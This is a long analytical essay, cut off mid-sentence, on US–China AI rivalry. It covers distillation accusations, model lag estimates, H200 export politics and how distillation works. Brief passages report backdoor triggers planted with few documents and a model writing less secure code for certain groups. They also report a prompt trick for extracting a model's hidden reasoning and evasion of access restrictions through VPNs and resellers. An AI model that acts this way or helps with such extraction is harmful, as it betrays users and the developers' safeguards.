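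Mahmood's testimony also weakens his premise about talent. He told the committee that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American laboratories and research institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China. He presented the figure as evidence of an insider threat, but it also means Chinese universities educate a large share of the people who do frontier research. Developers in China can recruit from the same universities and read the same published papers as everyone else.

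### Commercial motives and double standards

American developers have a commercial interest in restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Moonshot's K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a text ranking by the evaluator Arena and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights. A cheaper model with downloadable weights threatens companies that sell access to private models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

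An accuser's commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else check the evidence, though it doesn't make the accusation false. Other American companies have the opposite interest. The commerce ministry says nearly 200 US start-ups have urged the government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

The ministry's main charge of double standards is that American companies distil Chinese models too. It says the companies' own technical reports disclose this, but it names no company or report. One public case of American reliance on a Chinese model involved weights that the Chinese developer had published, rather than distillation. According to TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*, the American software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged this only after a user of X pointed it out. Moonshot's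 Kimi account on X confirmed that the two companies had an authorised commercial partnership.

American companies may well distil Chinese models too. The important difference would then be permission, because a developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence invites others to build on them, and the American terms of use do not. The ministry effectively answers this by complaining that the American terms are unfair, since breaking them looks less like theft if they are an abuse of market power.

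CyberScoop raises another inconsistency, which neither of the ministry's statements mentions. Artists, authors and media organisations are suing the American developers who object to distillation, and say the companies illegally trained on their work. In both disputes, a developer is accused of using material that others produced to build a commercial product without their agreement. The legal claims differ, since authors rely mainly on copyright and AI companies mainly on their terms of use. The companies also accuse the distillers of using fraudulent accounts.

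I think this is a fair criticism of the companies' moral position, but it says nothing about how much Chinese models owe to distillation.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Mahmood relies on an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. Epoch reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood's argument needs the lag to be steady, which the average alone does not establish because the lag could have varied widely. He says that Epoch's index showed the same pattern of Chinese models following closely until early April 2026.

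K3's results suggest a smaller gap. In the test results that Moonshot published, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but trailed Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, only weeks before the Chinese company's model overtook it on these tests in July.

This comparison warrants caution because Moonshot chose which results to publish, and developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. It also covers only released models. Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public in April, so the gap between American and Chinese companies' internal models could be wider than the gap between their released ones.

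### Why a small gap fits either account

Mahmood treats a steady gap as a sign of copying, while the commerce ministry sees a small gap as a sign of originality. Neither inference is reliable, because a developer can stay a few months behind whether or not it copies.

Suppose that a Chinese developer always has a fifth of its American rival's computing power, and that both use the same published methods. Suppose also that more chips and better methods together multiply each company's effective computing power by ten every year. When the American company reaches a given level, the Chinese developer needs fivefold growth to match it. That takes log 5 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.7 years, or a little over eight months. The gap stays constant because both companies improve at the same rate.

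If the yearly improvement is only threefold, the expected gap becomes log 5 ÷ log 3, or about a year and a half. An observed gap of seven months would then suggest that the Chinese developer had help, which could be distillation, stolen know-how, smuggled chips or unusually good engineers. These numbers are invented for illustration, but the length of a real gap is likewise evidence of copying only if one already knows how fast the field is improving and how much computing power each side really has.

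The ministry's argument from release dates has a similar weakness, because a developer can distil a succession of American models over a year and then release its own a few weeks after the latest American one. Leading in one capability doesn't prove independence either, since a company can combine outputs from several teacher models with further training of its own and produce a model that outperforms each of them at a particular task.

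A better test would be whether Chinese models keep pace when copying becomes harder. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as those defences improve. If the defences work and Chinese models still keep pace, that would be strong evidence against the claim that distillation is the core of their development. The result would be hard to interpret if the supply of chips changed at the same time.

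### Where the two accounts part

The disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

- **How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?** The American agencies call it the core. An analyst impressed by K3's architecture could accept that distillation happens and still think it a supplement to the company's own work.
- **Has anyone stolen the weights of a frontier American model?** Mahmood says insiders believe that foreign states do this regularly. A Chinese company that had such a file would have much less need to send an American model millions of questions.
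- **How does training know-how reach China?** It could travel in stolen documents, in the heads of researchers who change jobs, or in published papers. Chinese developers could also work much of it out for themselves.
- **How much American computing power do Chinese developers get through smuggling and rental?** If the answer is a lot, they are less short of chips than Mahmood assumes, and distillation has less to explain. They would still depend on American technology, but in a different way.
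- **Is the Chinese state behind it?** The possible answers run from a campaign that Beijing coordinates, through tacit encouragement, to companies acting for their own profit while officials look on.

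## A third view: Beijing wants some American technology and refuses the rest

Mahmood and China's commerce ministry disagree about how Chinese companies keep up, but both judge them by how close their models come to the best American ones. In April 2026 Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that this may be the wrong measure. He argued that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race" and that Americans are wrong to assume Beijing shares their fixation on the most advanced model.

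### Capability and reach

Lohn says American companies are racing to build the most capable system, whatever it takes. Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could replace large parts of the workforce and improve itself, giving its owner a runaway advantage. Chinese developers want as many people as possible to use their models, so they give away models that cost less to develop and are good enough for many purposes. A company that downloads one can run it on its own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic, and Lohn says that even major American companies do this. American providers lose sales as a result. Washington also loses leverage, because a country with a decent Chinese alternative has less to fear from losing access to American AI.

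Some evidence suggests that the Chinese models are reaching American users. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models averaged 11 percent of usage in the previous year but stayed above 30 percent every week from early February 2026 and peaked at 46 percent, according to Straight Arrow News' *China weighs pulling AI models as US reliance comes into focus*. The same article cites a note from the bank Citi saying that Chinese models cost 18 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), against an average of $4 for comparable American ones. OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the American market.

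However, a developer that couldn't get enough chips would also end up offering cheap models slightly behind the best, whatever it preferred, so the popularity of Chinese models doesn't show that China chose a different race. China's response when the United States offers it technology is better evidence, because a shortage can't explain why China would refuse an offer.

### American services and the fear of hidden behaviour

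Both sides keep American AI services out of China. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services, wherever they operate, if firms in unsupported regions such as China own more than 50 percent of them, RTÉ reported. Beijing blocks the same services with the Great Firewall, its system for filtering foreign internet traffic.

Lohn suggests that Chinese leaders may fear relying on technology that a foreign country could cut off in a crisis or war. Washington gave them a new reason to fear this in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's top models. According to DW, the New York Times thought the order was broad enough to exclude Anthropic's own employees in Canada or Britain.

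They also have reason to worry about what a foreign model might do without its users knowing. A developer can train its worldview into a model, or plant a trigger, an input that changes how the model behaves. Lohn cites American research that planted a trigger with just 250 documents. He also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that a DeepSeek model wrote code with more security flaws when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. That finding doesn't show that anyone intended this. But officials who know that a Chinese model can treat users differently are unlikely to assume that American models never do.

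In July 2026 a developer found code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that tried to detect whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory. Anthropic said that it had added the code in March to combat distillation and would remove it, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool. A security platform of China's industry ministry said that Claude Code contained a serious "security-backdoor vulnerability", MLex reported. A back door normally gives an outsider access to a computer, which is more serious than identifying where a user is. If the ministry meant the same code, its term was probably an exaggeration.

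Other warnings went beyond Anthropic's software. In March the authorities told government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install the AI agent OpenClaw on office computers, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). The Ministry of State Security warned people who reach American models through resellers about weak encryption, retained data and sellers who substitute a different model, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Xu Yanjun, who tried to obtain GE's engine secrets, was an officer of the same ministry. An intelligence service can want a foreign design for its own engineers and still object to Chinese companies sending their data to a foreign supplier.

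### Permitted chips that Beijing held back

Chips are a clearer test, because for much of 2026 Washington was willing to sell more of them than Beijing would let in.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, once 95 percent, fell to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. When the administration moved to allow sales again that July, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that Chinese manufacturers couldn't replace the H20 at close to Nvidia's scale, citing an estimate by BIS head Jeffrey Kessler that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Nvidia later said that Chinese authorities had blocked imports of American AI chips to protect domestic industry, and a spokesperson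 linked this to large write-offs of unsold stock, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Defends Meetings With Woman*.

The H200 is a much stronger chip, though it dates from 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. Chinese regulators called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they needed, according to UDN's timeline *美中審批卡關 輝達推動H200晶片銷中相關時間軸*. A month later Beijing told companies to pause their purchases, then allowed purchases only in "special circumstances", which Tom's Hardware took to mean university laboratories. In late January Reuters reported that the three companies had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, on conditions that officials were still settling, but no orders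 followed.

On 24 February David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, testified to Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters on 17 March that the company had the approvals it needed. On 22 April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that there were still no sales because the Chinese government wanted to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry", according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. The office of Senator Coons (2026) published a letter that cited Huang's statement and asked Lutnick for the numbers. By 14 July shipments had begun, but Kessler told a House committee that the number was "very few", according to AsiaOne's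 *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

Beijing relaxed its position slightly that summer. Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy a limited number of Nvidia chips for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese processors where possible for inference (running finished models). The Information reported this, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200 chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Most of the chips that Washington had licensed for the two companies had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case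 import licenses* (James, 2026).

In early November two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to cross the border. That would be three times Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output of advanced chips for 2025. The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Even at $20,000 a chip, that would pay for only 120,000. Perhaps Nvidia still owned most of the stock, or perhaps the estimate was too high. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but did not explain why.

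Lutnick put all the blame on Beijing, which suited an administration under attack for allowing the sales. American conditions also caused delay. They required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and capped sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. In February Lutnick himself had said that Nvidia "must live with" the licence terms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). But these conditions can't explain the later shortfall. Washington licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional documents that Goel describes in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. If several companies each received about 10,000, less than a tenth of the licensed number had probably reached the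 mainland by November. Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, sometimes over other departments' objections, according to a report in The Information cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

So Beijing did turn away a large amount of computing power that Chinese companies wanted, as Lohn's argument would predict. Its reason is less certain. It may care little about frontier models, or it may want very much to lead and think it can only do so safely on Chinese chips. In the second case, Beijing would be accepting slower progress now in return for independence later, because every H200 that Alibaba buys is an order that Huawei doesn't get, and Huawei needs orders to improve its products.

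### What each channel offers

The Chinese government turns away American chips that export rules permit, while companies and people in China obtain forbidden ones and copy American models. Lohn calls the Chinese incentives "mixed". They are easier to understand when each kind of technology is considered separately, because some kinds leave the buyer or thief more dependent on an American supplier than others.

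Stolen **weights** would give a Chinese agency a model that Anthropic could not switch off. They would be most useful for a model the agency can't get any other way, such as Mythos. Chinese officials worried that the United States would use Mythos against China, according to a Reuters report cited in Segye Ilbo's *‘AI 기술장성’ 쌓는 中…딥시크도 자체칩 속도*. An agency with a copy could attack foreign networks. It could also search Chinese software for the flaws an American attacker would find, so even a purely defensive service would have a motive to steal the model. Neither use has much to do with selling cheap models around the world. Lohn thinks China had only limited reasons to steal AI until models gained this kind of tactical value.

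The motive for acquiring **outputs** is mainly to save computing power and research costs. The finished student model runs without a connection to the teacher, but its developer needs access to newer American models to repeat the process and risks training on answers that the teacher's owner has tampered with. Lohn notes that the source code Anthropic accidentally leaked in the spring of 2026 included a routine for poisoning models that try to copy its product. Beijing nonetheless seems less worried about this dependence than about dependence on American chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) says Chinese leaders have pressed companies to use domestic hardware but have not put the same pressure on their training methods.

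**Know-how** best fits a policy of self-reliance. A team that understands how to train a frontier model can keep building new ones even if the United States cuts off every product and service. Know-how also carries little risk of hidden behaviour, since engineers can read a training method and test it on a small model before they rely on it.

Beijing wants American **chips** to fill a gap until Chinese factories can. In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts said that Beijing meant the H200 purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and remained focused on self-sufficiency. The rule about inference is consistent with this motive. Running models for customers takes large numbers of chips every day, which creates steady demand for Chinese processors, even inferior ones. The H200's advantage matters most in training. Smuggled chips, which Lohn values in the billions of dollars,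 help to fill the same gap.

**People** can bring some of everything, and a recruit may still have friends at the old laboratory. Lohn describes both "carrots" and "sticks". The carrots include the Thousand Talents Program, a government scheme to attract experts from abroad. For sticks, he cites Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to make people living overseas return, but he gives no example of an AI researcher it forced home. He also thinks American policies helped China recruit by driving foreign researchers away.

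### The state, the company and the individual

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from treating the Chinese government and Chinese companies as a single actor. The government has to think about war, censorship and the survival of a domestic chip industry, while a company has to release a competitive model this year. DeepSeek's chief executive called the ban on AI chip shipments his biggest problem, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025.

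The companies' behaviour shows how much they want American technology. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters. Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes to the American conditions on H200 sales, which an Nvidia lawyer passed on to the US government, according to a congressional committee's account in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. ByteDance and Ant Financial have got around Anthropic's restrictions through cloud services, Singapore subsidiaries or VPNs, which disguise a user's location, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*.

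Companies also have their own reasons to refuse American products. Alibaba told its staff to replace Claude Code with its own tool, Qoder, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*. The ban protected Alibaba's code from a tool it didn't trust and helped a product that competes with Claude.

Individuals often have simpler motives. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented a market of "transfer stations" that openly resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Most of their customers presumably want help with their work and don't plan to train a model. Smugglers want profit, and an engineer who leaves an American laboratory may want to take a better job, start a company or live near his parents.

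These motives can conflict. A company that buys smuggled H200s breaks American rules and may also undermine Beijing's attempt to create customers for Huawei. Lohn says the smuggling has continued despite American and Chinese restrictions. Smuggling alone is therefore not evidence that the Chinese government wants the chips.

### Whether Beijing is pursuing general AI

Lohn's contrast would be too sharp if the Chinese state were also racing for AGI, and its plans offer some evidence that it is. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to help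 China lead in AI and other advanced technologies. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun describes the new plan as more confident than the mood five years earlier, when policymakers mostly hoped not to fall too far behind. Janes reports that the planners also give priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems.

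The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the reference to AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, and says the planners probably didn't understand what they were writing about. Trivium reads the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that making today's models bigger is the only route to more general AI, or doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

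Even the translation is uncertain, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a system with many uses rather than one that surpasses people at everything. A commenter on the same post argues for that translation and says that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another reply argues that the term's inclusion in a five-year plan still matters, because officials' promotions usually depend on carrying out the plan's priorities.

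Most specialists who have written about the plan put more weight on diffusion, the spread of AI through factories, hospitals, offices and government. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes a policy that favours broad deployment over an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. Arcesati's commentary for the Berlin institute MERICS, *China's next five-year bet on AI*, likewise stresses self-reliance and diffusion, along with "a lot of hype". The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that many passages on AI repeat, almost word for word, the government's August 2025 "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. It interprets the brief mention of AGI as a sign that Beijing was still concentrating on nearer-term applications.

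These documents support Lohn on Beijing's main priority, but they don't show that Beijing is indifferent to the frontier. When officials let in some H200s, they reserved them for training, which developers must do to build better models. Chinese companies are also more ambitious than the phrase "good enough" suggests. Moonshot's K3, released less than three months after Lohn testified, beat the best American models on some tests. This evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of his argument, that Beijing may want frontier AI but be unwilling to depend on American suppliers to get it sooner.

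### What would show that the motives are changing

Import policy is probably the easiest sign to watch. If Beijing allowed in hundreds of thousands of H200s and sent most of them to a few frontier developers, it would have begun to put speed ahead of independence. Spreading the same chips among hospitals, manufacturers and local governments would fit better with a policy of diffusion.

A Chinese retreat from open models would be harder to reconcile with a race for reach. In June and July 2026 the commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, Reuters reported. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of Chinese AI technology a national-security offence. Participants at a separate roundtable in May had discussed letting developers release basic open models after a simple filing, while keeping the most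 sensitive models private or inside China. Reuters' sources didn't know whether or when any limits would take effect. Such limits would not prove that China had joined the race for AGI, because Beijing might also restrict a model that was good at finding software flaws for the same reasons Washington restricted Mythos.

Beijing could also tell Chinese developers to stop training on the outputs of American models. That would suggest that its fear of dependence and tampering now extended from chips to training methods, and the companies would lose a cheap source of data.

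Finally, if American chips are only a stopgap, demand for smuggled ones should fall as Chinese chips improve. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese executives, 65 percent were testing or evaluating Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, more than for any other processor, according to Segye Ilbo. But testing a chip falls far short of training a frontier model on it. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

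## How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

Chinese researchers have published papers in which they train Chinese models on the answers of American ones. American companies say that Chinese developers also do this secretly and on a much larger scale. It is harder to establish how much the finished models gain, which depends on what one model can learn from another's answers.

### From prompts to a trained student

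A customer of Claude or ChatGPT mostly gets only text, not the probabilities that Google's 2015 method used. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI therefore thinks "synthetic data" is a better description of today's practice, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

A model gets its general knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text. Developers then refine it in post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good worked solutions, and continue with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts hard problems and is rewarded when it succeeds.

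A distiller first decides which skill it wants, such as repairing faulty software, and prepares a large and varied set of prompts that require that skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send that prompt once, but variations sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation.

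The distiller then collects the answers and, if it can, the reasoning behind them. The reasoning is more useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer, so many American developers hide it. Anthropic says DeepSeek got around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the steps that might have led there. Those steps may differ from how Claude would have solved the problem, but the student can still learn from them.

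The distiller then filters the answers, which can involve running code against tests, comparing mathematical results with known solutions, or asking a strong model to weed out errors and duplicates. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small version of this process in November 2024, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 examples in two languages.

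The last step is fine-tuning. The student predicts each piece of the teacher's answer, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the right prediction more likely. The Shanghai researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model from Alibaba this way, and could then use what it had learned without querying OpenAI's model again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is the attraction for developers short of computing power, since they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

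A teacher can also act as a judge during reinforcement learning. The student makes several attempts at a task, the teacher grades them, and the training program reinforces the attempts that scored well, so the student never has to see an answer that the teacher wrote. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that this matters most for tasks where success is hard to check, such as converting a large program into another programming language.

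### What transfers and what doesn't

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights.) DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had produced. That copy solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The other copy, trained through trial and error (reinforcement learning) without a teacher model, solved 47 percent. R1 itself solved 79.8 percent. For a developer with a decent base model, training it on a stronger model's output was therefore cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning.

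The same paper shows the limits of distillation. DeepSeek trained a much smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on those examples, and it solved only 28.9 percent of the problems. The examples were the same, so the difference in scores came from the models being trained.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues at Berkeley trained a Qwen model on 17,000 examples of long reasoning, which raised its score on the same competition by 40 percentage points and its score on a programming test by 8. They then altered the examples to see what the model was learning from them. Training on reasoning that ended in wrong answers lowered its accuracy by only 3.2 percent, but shuffling or deleting steps reduced it substantially. This suggests the model was mainly learning how to organise its reasoning (trying an approach, checking it, going back)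 and already knew the mathematics.

Format, reasoning style and routines for coding and tool use should transfer well for this reason. A model can learn from a few thousand examples when to open a file, run a test and try again. In a February 2026 paper that Reuters found, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents, using plans that GPT-4o had generated.

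General knowledge is much harder to get through distillation. The distilled data contains only what the developer's prompts drew out of the original model, so the student model relies on its own pretraining for everything else. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers can also mix distilled text into pretraining. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on beren.io, says frontier models' output is an efficient way to get a model to start reasoning, especially when a developer adds it before post-training. But it concludes that distillation is far from the primary driver of Chinese progress.

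These experiments used students much smaller than DeepSeek's or Moonshot's flagship models, and in DeepSeek's case the company owned the teacher and could see all its reasoning. Someone distilling Claude from outside has worse material to train on. A large, well-trained model also has less to learn than an untrained one.

### What the American companies allege

OpenAI sent its memo to the House Select Committee on China and released it publicly on 12 February 2026, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The memo accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees access its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to The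 News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Anthropic published its count of over 16 million exchanges eleven days later. It attributed over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The distillers concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic said it had matched technical details of the requests to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's requests fitted the timing of its product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic described this evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

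In a June letter to senators, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of illicitly distilling its models, citing 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September, Anthropic's total for Chinese developers was nearly 200 million, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to ThePrint. The June and September counts cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

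The September total may also include requests from Moonshot's own customers. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had silently passed such requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. It relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Real customers' questions make excellent prompts, and Anthropic says Moonshot trained on the responses. But Moonshot could sell a reply to a customer without keeping it for training, so the number of exchanges doesn't reliably measure how much training data it kept.

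Google reported a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to extract a model's reasoning. Mahmood testified that Google was among the companies that had accused Chinese developers, but CNAS notes that Google did not explicitly identify who was responsible.

These companies can read the questions that reach their own systems, but intermediaries often hide who is asking. None of the companies can see what happens to the answers afterwards.

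### Checking the joint advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory of 8 September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and they list American models that served as teachers for each company. The list for DeepSeek has serious problems.

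According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models came out after both releases. DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1, so the table also shows the earliest update that each American model could have influenced, allowing about a month to collect its answers and train on them.

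| American model on the list | Public release | Earliest version of V3 or R1 it could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
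| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1 update, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't the names of any OpenAI products. The agencies probably mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

If "R1 and V3" refers to the whole series of updates, most of the list becomes possible. But either the period or the list is still wrong, because nobody could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. Anthropic released it at the end of September that year.

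The more generous reading also leaves little evidence about the original R1. R1 was remarkable for its long reasoning, and OpenAI's o1 was the leading model of that kind while DeepSeek was developing R1, but the agencies don't list o1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied ordinary answers for R1's training, but they did not reason at length as R1 does. DeepSeek said in the Nature version of its R1 paper, published in September 2025, that it didn't intentionally put synthetic OpenAI data into pretraining, though the web pages it collected contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written.

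The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone download, run and modify the model, even commercially, and doesn't forbid training on its outputs. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account. Its use is therefore not evidence of unauthorised distillation, unless Moonshot reached the model through a hosting service with stricter terms. The list also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that would have been an odd choice of teacher in 2025.

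The agencies' most important claim about Moonshot is that it took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios made the same charge in July, and the same doubt applies, since Moonshot announced K3 only weeks after Fable's release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some indirect support, as it mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. According to The Next Web, the campaigns Anthropic found all targeted generally available models, so that model was presumably Fable. This makes it more likely that somebody distilled Fable, but it doesn't show that K3 benefited.

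The underlying intelligence could be right despite the careless dates, since a list like this could come from records of real requests that someone later matched to the wrong Chinese models. But in the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the NSA, CISA and FBI don't give the number of exchanges or explain how they know which answers went into which model. They base their claim that distillation is the core of the companies' work on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows that the companies wanted the data enough to go to some trouble for it, but not how much the data improved their models.

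### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The agencies also object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It stated in the same passage that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data".

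The agencies are right that the $5.6 million figure doesn't include the cost of data, but DeepSeek never claimed that it did. The figure also has larger omissions, including salaries, failed experiments and R1's own training, so anyone who quoted it as the whole cost of building R1 was mistaken.

Distilled data would probably not have added much to DeepSeek's costs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning, according to CNAS. Buying them all from an American company at $15 per million would have cost $96,000, less than 2 percent of $5.6 million. The bill would be higher if DeepSeek discarded many answers or paid for long prompts. The agencies may be using "true cost" to mean what the American developer spent to build the teacher model. That would be an enormous sum, but the American company paid it, and it isn't part of any customer's bill.

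### What 16 million exchanges would buy

The same arithmetic helps with Anthropic's February allegation. Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, and that Claude's output cost $15 per million tokens. Then

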